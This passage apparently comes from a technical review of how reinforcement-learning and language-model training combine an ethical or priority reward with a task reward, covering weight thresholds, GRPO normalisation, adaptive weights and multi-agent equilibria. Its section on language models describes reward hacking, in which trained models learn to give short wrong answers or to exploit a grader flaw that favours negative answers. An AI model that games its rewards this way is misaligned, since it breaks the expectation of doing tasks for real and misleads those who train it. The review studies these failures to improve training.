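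| Weight w | d | Largest shortfall in V_e | Largest shortfall in V_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.107 | 10.7 | 0.107 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.092 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.022 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.011 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 0.010 | 10.1 |

As the weight grows, the guarantee for the priority improves quickly at first, then levels off at 0.01, because a larger weight cannot correct errors about the priority itself. The guarantee for the task gets steadily worse. At a weight of 1,000, it no longer excludes the Wanderer, which bins the garbage and never reaches its goal.

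Errors that grow with the weight are common in practice. A neural network that predicts values to within 1% of their range is fairly accurate. But in the civility game V_e runs from −10 to 2.4, so at a weight of 100 the range is about 1,240 and the error can reach about 12, three times the difference in task value between Unethical and Ethical.

Random accidents can also make differences in task reward hard to detect. Suppose 1% of runs end in an accident that the agent can't prevent, and two policies differ by 1 unit of task value. At a weight of 10, the accidents give each run's score a standard deviation of about 1, so eight runs of each policy are enough to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.5. At a weight of 1,000, the standard deviation is about 100, and the same precision requires about 79,000 runs of each.

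Very large penalties also hinder exploration, which is a likely reason the ROSARL team's agents learned more slowly with them. A sensible weight is therefore well above the threshold but not orders of magnitude above it, and choosing one requires a rough idea of where the threshold is.

### Pac-Man and the forbidden ghosts

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) compares a weighted sum with a lexicographic method on a small version of Pac-Man. The board is a 5 × 3 grid with eleven food pellets, one power pellet and one ghost that moves at random. Pac-Man gains 500 points for eating all the food, loses 500 if the ghost catches it, and loses 1 at every step. After eating the power pellet, it can eat the ghost for another 200 points.

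The priority is a duty to be benevolent. Neufeld wrote general rules instead of listing the forbidden moves: eating a person is not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. A theorem prover applies the rules to the current state, and the agent receives a penalty whenever the prover can prove that its action is forbidden. The prover can also act as a supervisor that blocks forbidden actions during play.

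The lexicographic agent keeps the actions with the highest estimated priority value and picks the one with the highest estimated task value among them. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games:

| Agent | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | no | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Weighted sum | no | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
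| Lexicographic | no | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Task reward only | yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |
| Lexicographic | yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Both methods learned the same policy, under which Pac-Man still ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. Too small a weight can't explain this, because the lexicographic agent doesn't use one. The violations were also avoidable, since with the supervisor the same agents ate only one ghost, which Pac-Man collided with just as he ate the power pellet.

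The supervised agents also won more games, and their average score was about 15 points higher, though the score difference may be chance. Behaviour that is much better on the priority and no worse on the task has a higher weighted sum at every positive weight, so the unsupervised agents had not found the optimum of the sum they were trained on. Neufeld observes that the unsupervised agents broke the rule about as often as they lost the game, which also suggests incomplete learning, possibly because a table of values starting at zero makes any untried action look perfectly compliant.

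The supervisor alone is a poor substitute for training. The agent that learned only from the task reward planned to eat the ghost, and the supervisor stopped it at the last moment, so it won fewer than half its games. Neufeld compares this to a car that drives all the way to a private road before learning that it must turn back.

A second experiment used a larger maze with a blue ghost and an orange one. The agents estimated values from a few features of the board, such as how many ghosts were one step away, instead of storing them in a table. After 300 training games, the weighted-sum agent won 91.9% of its test games and ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with 1,669 for the agent without a priority. Adding the supervisor reduced this to 21. Some violations were now unavoidable by the time the supervisor could act, because Pac-Man can get trapped between two edible ghosts.

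The lexicographic agent never left its starting position, where it was certain not to eat a ghost. If every route through the maze carries some risk, a strict priority requires the agent to stay there. But estimation errors could produce the same result even if a safe route existed, because the agent considers the task only to break ties, and two equally safe actions would rarely have exactly equal estimates. The weighted sum tolerates small errors of this kind.

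Neufeld then gave Pac-Man permission to eat the blue ghost. The weighted-sum agent kept avoiding both ghosts because its features did not distinguish their colours. With a separate feature for each ghost, it ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones in 1,000 games. More training or a larger weight would not have helped with the original features, because they could not represent the rule.

### Does the size of the penalty matter?

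Neufeld concludes that the size of the penalty is irrelevant, based on a theorem that a policy that is ethical under one penalty, meaning that it maximises V_e from every state, is ethical under any other. The theorem holds because changing the penalty from −1 to −10, for example, multiplies every policy's V_e by ten, so the same policies maximise it. The exact lexicographic optimum doesn't change either.

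In a weighted sum, however, the product of the weight and the penalty matters, as it did when the civility game's rewards changed scale. If Pac-Man can eat a ghost for 200 points without affecting the rest of the game, a penalty of 1 requires a weight above 200, and a penalty of 100 requires a weight above 2. Neufeld refers to the Ethical Embedding algorithm for choosing the weight, so the size of the penalty is irrelevant only if the designer reruns that algorithm after every change.

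The theorem also assumes that all violations carry the same penalty. Neufeld notes that this is a problem for duties that apply only after the agent has broken another one. If an agent should have done a but can now do only b or c, a uniform penalty gives it no reason to choose b, even when b is the better way to make up for the failure. Graded penalties could favour b, but their relative sizes would then affect which policies count as ethical.

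### Language models and vanishing weights

Developers often train language models on several rewards at once, such as correctness and brevity, or helpfulness and harmlessness. Training cannot make such large networks exactly optimal. Common training methods also rescale the rewards, so the weight used in training may differ from the one the designer chose.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used training method. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses. GRPO calculates each response's weighted reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's *advantage*, which determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that response.

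Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, show that the division can erase a weight. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, which is a priority weight of 9. On a hard problem, none of eight responses is correct and one is short. The short one earns 0.1 and the rest earn nothing, so its advantage is

(0.1 − 0.0125)/0.0331 = 2.65.

If the weight on brevity were 0.0001 instead, the advantage would still be 2.65. The model therefore learns to give short wrong answers as quickly as if brevity were the only objective.

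Without the division by the group's standard deviation, a large enough weight on correctness would make the serious attempt optimal. If a serious attempt is correct with probability ρ and a short guess never is, guessing gains 1 unit of brevity and loses ρ units of correctness on average, so w* = 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.2, any weight above 5 is enough. But suppose GRPO trains on groups of seven serious attempts and one guess. In 21% of groups, all seven attempts fail and the guess gets an advantage of 2.65. In the others, its advantage is negative but usually much smaller in magnitude. The guess's average advantage is +0.33 at a weight of 9, and still +0.13 as the weight goes to infinity. Training therefore makes guessing more common at every weight.

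Li and colleagues tested this on two sizes of the language model Qwen3, with correct answers to mathematics problems as the priority. The second reward was either for answers under 200 tokens or, to imitate a flaw in a grader, for negative final answers. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. The table gives the share of new problems that each model solved in at least one of four attempts:

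| Training | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answers | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Adaptive (Lagrangian) weight | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
| Second reward only if correct | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

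Equal weights fail even in theory, since a weight of 1 is below 1/ρ unless success is certain. The 0.9 and 0.1 weights protected correctness in only one of the four cases. On the smaller model, every weight Li and colleagues tried for negative answers, from 0.1 to 0.5, eventually led to negative answers almost every time, though this took longer with lower weights.

Their own method, in the last row, gives 0 for a wrong answer, however short, 0.5 for a correct long answer and 1 for a correct short one. With this reward, responses shrank by 33% on the smaller model and 44% on the larger one. Li and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, training with this reward converges on the behaviour that favours correctness whenever success is possible.

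This is still not a lexicographic priority, because a model that always gives correct but long answers earns 0.5 on average, while one that is correct 60% of the time and always brief earns 0.6. The simplified model excludes trading correctness for brevity, because both of its actions are equally likely to produce an answer that is correct and brief. Such trades may explain why models trained with the method solved 3 to 5 percentage points fewer problems than those trained on correctness alone when the second reward was for brevity.

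### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward within the group of responses before weighting and summing, to preserve information that GRPO loses. In a group of two responses, GRPO gives the better one the same advantage whether it earned one more reward than the other or two more, while GDPO gives it twice the advantage when it earned two more.

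The method also changes the relative weight of the rewards, because dividing each reward by its standard deviation turns a priority weight of w into w · σ_0/σ_e, where σ_0 and σ_e are the standard deviations of the secondary and the priority reward in that group. If four of eight responses are short and one is correct, the effective weight is 1.5w. If none is correct, the priority reward does not vary and drops out, so the method still rewards only brevity on hard prompts. *MO-GRPO* (2025), which also normalises by variance, aims to make all rewards contribute evenly, which is the opposite of giving one priority. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, models trained with it solved between 2% and 22% of problems, about as few as those trained with equal weights.

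Liu and colleagues tested whether weights could give correctness priority over a 4,000-token length limit. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with a weight of 1 on correctness and 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 on length. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, under either normalisation. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it. The optimum on a polygon also stays at one corner over a range of weights and then jumps to another, so this insensitivity alone doesn't indicate bad learning. But when they trained a smaller model with equal weights, it reached the full length reward within about 100 steps while its correctness fell, so training at first improved the easier reward at the expense of the harder one.

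Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the reward did more to prioritise correctness than changing its weight, though Liu and colleagues do not prove that correctness always comes first.

### Weights that adapt during training

An adaptive weight can respond to violations only if normalisation preserves its effect. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, apply the adaptive weights of constrained MDPs to GRPO, with a limit on how often the model may break each rule. They show that adding the rewards before normalising them means that changing one weight also changes the common divisor, and so the influence of every other reward. They therefore normalise each reward before adding them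 together.

They tested this on a model that plans a car's route, with a target of 99% compliance for each rule. These are some results on real driving scenes:

| Training | No at-fault collision | Stays in drivable area | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| Fixed equal weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 0.954 |
| Fixed weights, 0.8 on drivable area | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 |
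| Adaptive weights, rewards added first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.868 |
| Adaptive weights, rewards normalised first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 |

In both fixed-weight rows, each reward is normalised before weighting. Even with 80% of the total weight on staying in the drivable area, the car left it more often than before training. The adaptive weights did better but missed the 99% target for both rules, so training with these limits did not guarantee that the car would meet them.

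On grade-school mathematics problems, Girgis and colleagues made brevity the objective and correctness a constraint. Their largest model answered 88.7% correctly, compared with 76.8% under GDPO, but used about twice as many tokens. The adaptive weight failed completely in Li and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the method added the rewards before normalising them.

Other adaptive methods adjust the weights as the model learns. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained Qwen3-8B to give accurate, concise and clear solutions to mathematics problems. Their method gives more weight to a reward if improving it also helps the others and the model still has much to learn about it. The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, while the weight on accuracy kept rising. With GRPO, the model reached an accuracy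 of 0.836 with 650 tokens per answer, compared with 831 tokens for the same accuracy under the best fixed weights.

The three sets of fixed weights gave accuracy a weight between 0.25 and 0.5, yet the accuracies were all between 0.830 and 0.836. Lu and colleagues prove that under their method the ratio between any two weights stays bounded, which prevents one reward from dominating. A strict priority instead needs a guarantee that the ratio stays above the threshold.

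*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) reports that most concurrent methods set their weights based on reward variance, training progress or conflicts between rewards. None of these criteria indicates which reward should come first. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026), for example, reweights rewards by how far the model has already mastered them. If a model masters the priority reward first, a method that shifts weight to unfinished rewards could push that reward's weight below its threshold just as the model has learned to respect the priority.

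### Helpfulness and harmlessness

When harmlessness is the priority, whether the guarantee survives depends heavily on the model that scores harmlessness. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) finds that scoring models trained on both goals do not consistently match those trained on one. A larger weight amplifies these errors because they are in the priority reward itself. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) used a classifier that detects toxic language but not compliance with unsafe requests. The language model scored 0.999 for harmlessness before training, so a high score afterwards would not be evidence that harmlessness had come first.

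*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) tested LambdaMix, a method that lets users choose the weights after training, on Qwen3.5-9B. Normalising each reward separately increased its hypervolume, a measure of the range of good trade-offs it covers, from 0.848 to 0.874. For exactly optimal policies, raising an objective's weight can never lower its value. With LambdaMix, raising the weight lowered the value once for helpfulness and never for harmlessness. With a model that received the weights in its prompt, this happened three times for helpfulness and twice for harmlessness.

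A limit on how far a model may move from its starting point can also prevent it from respecting the priority. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) varied the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness while holding the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model at 0.1. If the reference model responds harmfully with probability q, eliminating those responses requires a divergence of at least −ln(1 − q). If the target of 0.1 applied to a single prompt, the model could eliminate harmful responses to that prompt only if q was at most 9.5%. If q were 20%, at least 4.6% of the trained model's responses to that prompt would still be harmful, whatever the weights.

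## What changes when several agents learn at once?

A single agent trained on a weighted sum is trained to find the policy with the highest value. When several agents share an environment, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. The standard model is the *Markov game*, an MDP in which all agents act at every step, the next state depends on all their actions, and each agent receives its own rewards. If all the other agents keep their policies fixed, an agent has an ordinary MDP to solve, and an optimal policy for it is the agent's *best response*. When the others are learning too, their policies change, which changes the MDP and may change the best response.

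A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can raise its own value by changing only its own policy. Lin, He and colleagues (2025) show in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* how to construct one for any finite game with a fixed number of steps, by working backwards from the last step and letting the agents randomise. Unlike the optimal policies of an MDP, which all have the same value, two equilibria of the same game can have very different values.

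Suppose two hospital robots each carry half of a medical device and choose, at the same time, whether to go to ward A or ward B. Each earns 10 units of priority reward if they meet in A, 5 if they meet in B, and nothing if they miss each other. A robot that goes to A also earns 5 units of task reward, because its charger is there. At a weight of 2, a robot's score is:

| | Other robot goes to A | Other robot goes to B |
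|---|---|---|
| Goes to A | 25 | 5 |
| Goes to B | 0 | 10 |

Meeting in A and meeting in B are both equilibria. Meeting in B is worse for everyone, but a robot that switched to A alone would drop from 10 to 5. An "optimal policy" could mean a best response to whatever the other robot does, or one robot's part of the best pair of policies, and these can differ.

### Ethical equilibria

*An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) adapts the lexicographic optimum to games. An *ethical equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which agents receive only their priority rewards. In a *best-ethical equilibrium*, each agent's policy also has the highest task value among that agent's best responses on the priority, so it is lexicographically optimal given what the others do.

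Both meeting places in the hospital are best-ethical equilibria, because if one robot goes to B, the other cannot do better on the priority than by going there too. The definition only rules out joint policies that one agent could improve alone, so an equilibrium may still leave room for improvements that require two agents to change together.

In a finite game, a large enough weight makes any best-ethical equilibrium a Nash equilibrium of the weighted sum. If the other agents keep their equilibrium policies, each agent faces a finite MDP with its own threshold weight, and no agent gains by deviating when the weight is above the largest of these thresholds. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, found the same kind of threshold for players who receive their own payoff plus a multiple of the group's total payoff. The smallest multiple that makes a best outcome for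 the group an equilibrium is the largest ratio of a player's private gain from deviating to the group's loss. The outcome remains an equilibrium at every larger multiple.

This result is weaker than the single-agent theorem because other equilibria may remain. At any weight below 1, the hospital robots always go to A, the better ward, because the charger is worth more to each robot than a meeting in B. Above 1, meeting in B is also an equilibrium, however large the weight, so the robots may not coordinate on A.

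There may also be no best-ethical equilibrium. Suppose a security robot and a cleaning robot each choose one of two corridors. The security robot's priority is to patrol the corridor where the cleaner works, and the cleaner's priority is to avoid the security robot. Each earns 1 unit of priority reward if it succeeds, and the cleaner also earns 1 unit of task reward for working in the left corridor. In the only ethical equilibrium, both robots choose a corridor at random with equal odds. The cleaner then expects the same priority reward in either corridor, so it should always go left for the task reward. But the security robot would then always go left too, and the cleaner would earn more priority reward by going right.

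For any weight w above 1, the weighted sum still has an equilibrium, in which the cleaner goes left or right with equal probability and the security robot goes left with probability 1/2 + 1/(2w). At a weight of 10, that is 55%, so the cleaner could do better on the priority by always going right. The probability approaches one half as the weight grows but never reaches it, so no finite weight respects the priority exactly, even though the game has only one step and two actions for each robot.

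### A guarantee that relies on dominant policies

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues extended Ethical Embedding to several agents in 2023, under a condition that excludes both of these examples. A policy is *dominant* if it is a best response to everything the other agents might do. The theorem requires each agent to have a policy that maximises both its penalties value V_N and its praise value V_E whatever the others do, and that also has the highest task value among policies that are ethical against those others. Under the theorem, some finite weight then makes all these policies dominant for the weighted sum. Each agent could therefore learn its policy independently, without predicting the others.

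To find the weight, the 2023 method first computes the equilibrium with a lexicographic algorithm. It then holds all agents but one at their equilibrium policies, runs the single-agent Ethical Embedding algorithm for the remaining one, and repeats this for each agent. The largest of the resulting weights becomes the common weight. This calculation also assumes that an agent needs the strongest incentive when all the others already behave ethically. The assumption suits goals that a few agents can achieve for everyone, such as rescuing a child from a pond.

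The test is a gathering game with two agents on a 4 × 3 grid. Each agent needs ten apples to survive, and the more efficient agent gets the apple when both reach it at the same time. There is also a donation box. An agent loses 1 unit of task reward at every step when it has too few apples. It also gains 1 unit for gathering an apple and loses 1 for donating one. It earns 0.7 units of priority reward for donating a surplus apple while the box has room, and loses 1 unit of priority reward for taking from the box when it already has enough.

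When the box had room for five apples, the less efficient agent needed a weight of 2.6 and the other needed 1.6, so the common weight was 2.6. Both agents survived in all 50 test runs after training with Q-learning at that weight. Without the priority reward, the less efficient agent died in 60% of test runs.

Taken literally, the condition fails even in this small game. Suppose the less efficient agent needs one more apple before it can donate, and two apples are equally close. It should walk towards whichever apple the other agent leaves, so no single choice is best against everything the other might do. The 2023 paper's argument for dominance covers what an agent should do with its apples, but not how it should compete for them.

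The proof also covers only deterministic policies. If other agents can randomise, the threshold may have no upper limit. Suppose a courier collects meals from a food bank run by a second agent. At each visit, the second agent hands over a meal with probability q and otherwise closes the food bank for good. Every meal delivered earns 1 unit of priority reward. Before each visit, the courier chooses between a van, which can return for another meal, and a one-way train, which earns 1 unit of task reward if there is a meal to deliver. The van is never worse for the priority, but its advantage in priority reward depends on receiving two meals in a row, so that advantage shrinks roughly with q². The train's advantage in task reward shrinks only with q. At a discount factor of 0.7 per trip, the van is better only if the weight on the priority exceeds 0.43 when q is 1, 13 when q is 0.1, and 142 when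 q is 0.01. This threshold grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no finite weight makes the van dominant.

In *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the assumptions behind the 2023 method hardly ever hold in large, realistic environments. Besides dominance, the method requires agents to see the whole environment and the learning algorithm to find exact best responses.

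### Searching for a weight by training agents

The 2025 method of Mayoral-Macau and colleagues does not have these requirements, but it also lacks a proof that the search will succeed. It finds the weight by bisection, comparing newly trained agents with a set of reference agents. The reference agents learn with a lexicographic algorithm that extends a method from *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) to several agents.

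For each candidate weight, the search trains a new set of agents on the weighted sum and adds up their ethical returns, which are their discounted priority rewards. It accepts the weight if the total is within 4 units of the reference total. The search starts with the interval from 0 to 10 and stops when the interval is no wider than 0.2.

The test environments are larger versions of the gathering game, with five agents, a box that holds 15 apples, and 500 steps per run. Each has more than 10^64 states, far too many for the tables of values that the 2023 method uses. An agent now needs 40 apples to survive. Efficient agents succeed in 85% of their attempts to pick up an apple and inefficient ones in 15%, so the inefficient agents depend on donations. Two of the five agents are efficient in the first environment and four in the second. The final intervals imply the following searches:

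| Training run | Weight, 2 efficient agents | Accepted? | Weight, 4 efficient agents | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | yes | 5 | yes |
| 2 | 2.5 | yes | 2.5 | yes |
| 3 | 1.25 | no | 1.25 | no |
| 4 | 1.875 | no | 1.875 | yes |
| 5 | 2.1875 | no | 1.5625 | no |
| 6 | 2.34375 | no | 1.71875 | yes |

The chosen weights were therefore 2.5 and about 1.72. Donating an apple loses 1 unit of task reward and earns 0.7w, so it cannot increase the agent's total reward at weights below 1.43. The weights from the search are higher, probably in part because an agent can't gather apples during the step it spends donating.

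Each environment required seven training runs, including one for the reference agents. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues report a total of 420 million steps per environment. The six search runs, averaging 70 million steps each, already add up to that total, so it may not include the steps for the reference agents.

They then trained new agents at the chosen weights with an algorithm that lets each agent learn independently, whereas the search had used one that shares information during training. This matters because the designer of an environment may not control how other people's agents learn in it. The share of runs in which all five agents survived was:

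| Agents | 2 efficient agents | 4 efficient agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 100% | 99% |
| Trained on the weighted sum | 100% | 98% |
| Trained without the priority reward | 10% | 66% |

During the search, weights of 5 or more reduced the agents' task returns but increased their ethical returns only slightly. This supports looking for a small weight, at least in this game.

### Which equilibrium do the agents reach?

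The 2025 definition of an ethical environment requires only that *at least one* Nash equilibrium of the weighted sum be best-ethical. The hospital satisfies this at every positive weight, but above a weight of 1 the robots may still settle on ward B. Requiring every equilibrium to be best-ethical would often be too strict. For example, above a weight of 1 the hospital also has an equilibrium in which both robots choose at random, which is never best-ethical. Apt and Schäfer likewise define their threshold using "some" equilibrium, and remark that the version with "every" is not always very meaningful.

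Designers cannot avoid the problem by choosing weights more carefully. Lin and colleagues prove that the Nash equilibria of games with positive weights are exactly the sets of policies in which no agent can improve one of its own objectives without worsening another. They note that the set a learning algorithm returns depends on the algorithm as well as the weights.

The gathering game is a favourable case for the method because, as long as the box has room, donating a surplus apple changes an agent's immediate reward by 0.7w − 1 whatever the other agents do. An agent can therefore benefit from donating before the others learn to donate. The high survival rates are good evidence that the method works in games with this structure, but much weaker evidence that it works in games where ethical behaviour needs coordination.

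Bisection also assumes that the ethical return rises with the weight. This holds for a single agent that learns an exactly optimal policy, because the proof compares two policies in the same MDP. In a game, a new weight changes every agent's behaviour, which changes the MDP that each of the others faces. In the hospital, a search between 0 and 10 would first try a weight of 5. If the robots settled on ward B, the search would reject that weight and move up to 7.5, although a weight of 0.5 would have sent both robots to A.

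Research on altruism in games gives more reason for doubt. In a linear congestion game, players choose resources such as roads, whose cost to each user rises linearly with the number of users. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) compares selfish players with players who care as much about others' costs as their own. With selfish players, the best equilibrium can cost up to 1.58 times the social optimum. Altruistic players make the best equilibrium optimal, but the limit for the worst equilibrium rises from 2.5 to 3 times the optimum. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, also found that altruism raises the worst-case limit in congestion and cost-sharing games, though it lowers the limit in a simpler class of congestion games. These limits apply to whole classes of games, so they don't show that any particular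 game gets worse as its players become more altruistic.

In the 2024 experiments of Mayoral Macau and colleagues, raising the weight from 2.6 to 10 in a five-agent gathering game lowered the total ethical return from 37.4 to 36.7. No agent's ethical return rose, and all five did worse on the task. The difference in ethical return is small and may come from imperfect training, but such an error can also send a bisection search in the wrong direction.

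That earlier method calculated each new candidate weight instead of using bisection. It trained reference agents at a weight of 10 and selfish agents at a weight of 0, then calculated, for each agent, the weight at which its two scores were equal. The next candidate was the largest of these weights plus a small margin. The first candidate was good enough in both test environments, at 2.8 with three agents and 2.6 with five.

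This resembles the ratio method for one agent, but it compares everyone being selfish with everyone being ethical. An agent deciding whether to deviate compares its own two options while the others stay as they are. For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players might get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the priority reward is the total payoff, mutual cooperation beats mutual defection at any weight, so by this calculation no weight is necessary. But a player who defects alone gains 1 and reduces the total by 1, so the true threshold is 1. The 2024 algorithm would reach it only by raising the weight in small fixed steps, with a new training run for each.

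Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, look for a threshold by testing more directly where agents settle. Their agents keep a share of their own rewards and divide the rest among the others. Training starts with agents that have learned to be selfish, then gradually lowers the share they keep. If even these agents end up cooperating, cooperation is probably the only stable outcome. In a game where seven agents harvest apples, their total reward rose from 295 when they kept 33% of their rewards to 540 when they kept 29%, then was 510 at 25% and 524 at 22%.

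Willis and colleagues train five sets of agents from different starting points and use a statistical test to decide whether a result is worse than the best one. The 2025 bisection search evaluates each weight with only one training run. Repeating the runs, with some agents starting out selfish, would show whether a weight works reliably, but five runs per weight would make the search take five times as much computation.

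### What a total can hide

Adding up ethical returns can make two quite different outcomes look the same. In the environment with four efficient agents, the returns were:

| Agents | Ethical, reference | Ethical, weighted sum | Task, reference | Task, weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four efficient agents, total | 28.2 | 29.3 | 75.1 | 78.5 |
| One inefficient agent | 0.8 | 0.0 | −7.9 | −18.1 |
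| All five | 29.1 | 29.3 | 67.2 | 60.4 |

The total ethical return differs by only 0.2, well within the tolerance of 4, but the inefficient agent, which the donations should help, has a much lower task return. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues explain that the efficient agents learned to gather apples faster, which left fewer for the others. They describe the new agents' task returns as better than the reference agents', but only the efficient agents' returns improved, and the total fell by 10%.

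Survival rates don't measure the loss either. The inefficient agent still reaches 40 apples in at least 98% of runs, but an agent loses task reward on every step until it gets there, and the survival rate doesn't include how long that takes. The ethical reward measures how much agents donate, not how well off the recipient is.

Checking each agent's ethical return separately would also have missed the problem, because the inefficient agent's ethical return fell by only 0.8. To detect it, the designer would have to compare task returns agent by agent, which the search never does.

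## When is it better to keep the objectives separate?

Critics of weighted sums think that a total over several objectives can hide a loss on one of them, much as a total over several agents can hide a loss to one agent. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues argue in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018) that an agent has to consider conflicting factors under ethical, legal and safety frameworks alike, and that a single weighted reward is poorly suited to this. One of their objections is that the relative scale of the rewards strongly affects what the agent learns, which matters most when the agent has to achieve the priority completely.

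The alternative is to give the agent each reward separately, with a rule other than a weighted sum for choosing between actions.

### A weight belongs to one environment

Computing the weight addresses the objection about scale, because the Ethical Embedding algorithm calculates the weight from the rewards as the designer has scaled them. But the algorithm calculates it only for the environment it has analysed.

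Lisa Dargasz tested the algorithm in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. The agent delivers a package across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the water and drown unless the agent rescues them, and the agent may push someone in by walking into them on the bridge. The priority reward gives a penalty for pushing and a bonus for rescuing. The algorithm returned a weight of 0.53 when it counted only the usual starting state and 3.56 when it counted every state. The second weight is higher because an agent one step from delivering its package needs a strong incentive to turn back for a rescue.

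Small changes to the map also changed the weight:

| Environment | Weight |
|---|---|
| People fall in from the shore | 1.95 |
| People fall in from a bridge | 2.2 |
| Someone blocks the left bridge | 1.95 |
| Someone blocks the right bridge | 2.49 |

On a larger map, with three bridges and four people, the calculation ran past its limit of two hours.

A designer can sometimes reuse a weight after such a change, because any weight above the threshold works. A weight of 2.5 would have been enough for all four environments in the table, so Dargasz's conclusion that a weight can't be reused is too strong. The algorithm looks for the smallest sufficient weight, which leaves no room for change, so a designer who expects changes should add a generous margin. No margin covers every possible environment, though, because rare or delayed harm can raise the threshold without limit.

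Even if a weight still suffices after the environment changes, the designer may still have to retrain the agent. When the dangerous spot moved from the shore to the bridge, the agent trained on the weighted sum made only 61 rescues in the 791 runs where someone ended up in the water. Dargasz's own agent, which uses no such weight, made 99 rescues in 396 such runs before it learned a new rescue strategy.

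Separate objectives have a clearer advantage when people may change their minds about the trade-off. Vamplew and colleagues (2024) point out that an agent can learn a set of policies for different trade-offs and switch between them without retraining. They describe an agent by Harland and others that watches how a person reacts to each action. If the person seems displeased, the agent apologises, revises its model of the person's preferences and picks another policy. Most algorithms of this kind are efficient only for a few objectives, usually two to four.

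### Good episodes can offset bad ones

With a weighted sum, an agent's score depends only on averages, so one violation in half of its episodes counts the same as five violations in a tenth of them. The difference matters if the designer's rule is "at most one violation per episode", because only the second pattern breaks it.

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, by Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, studies this problem in Craftax, a survival game where agents gather resources and fight creatures. In the main test, killing a harmless creature for food is a violation. Growing plants for food is slower but isn't a violation. The paper compares four training methods. The first subtracts 10 points for each violation and may also end the episode. The second uses a weighted sum, with weights from 0.1 to 10. The third adapts the weight to keep the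 average number of violations below a limit. The fourth scores each episode as a whole.

For the fourth method, let R be the game reward so far in the episode, v the number of violations so far, and k the number that the designer tolerates. The score is

u = R / (1 + exp[−12 (k + 0.5 − v)]) − v.

The fraction is almost equal to R while v is at most k, and almost zero once v exceeds k. The agent's reward at each step is the change in u, so without discounting its rewards add up to the final score. With k = 1 and a game reward of 20, the first violation lowers the score by about 1 point and the second by about 21. The agent also sees its running totals, because the best action depends on how much of the budget is left.

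Without any ethical training, the agent scored 37.05 and killed a harmless creature in 95% of its episodes. Three of the trained agents had similar scores:

| Training | Average game reward | Episodes with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode score, k = 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Adaptive weight | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

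The agent with the fixed weight earned slightly more reward by committing nearly twice as many violations per step, so we should expect its worst episodes to be worse. The paper calls this comparison generous to the weighted sum because of the higher reward, but stricter weighted agents are better evidence. One earned only 32.9 and still averaged 1.18 violations in its worst tenth of episodes. Another, which had access to its running totals but trained on a weighted sum, averaged 1.12 at a game reward of 32.5. The difference therefore comes from the objective rather than the extra information.

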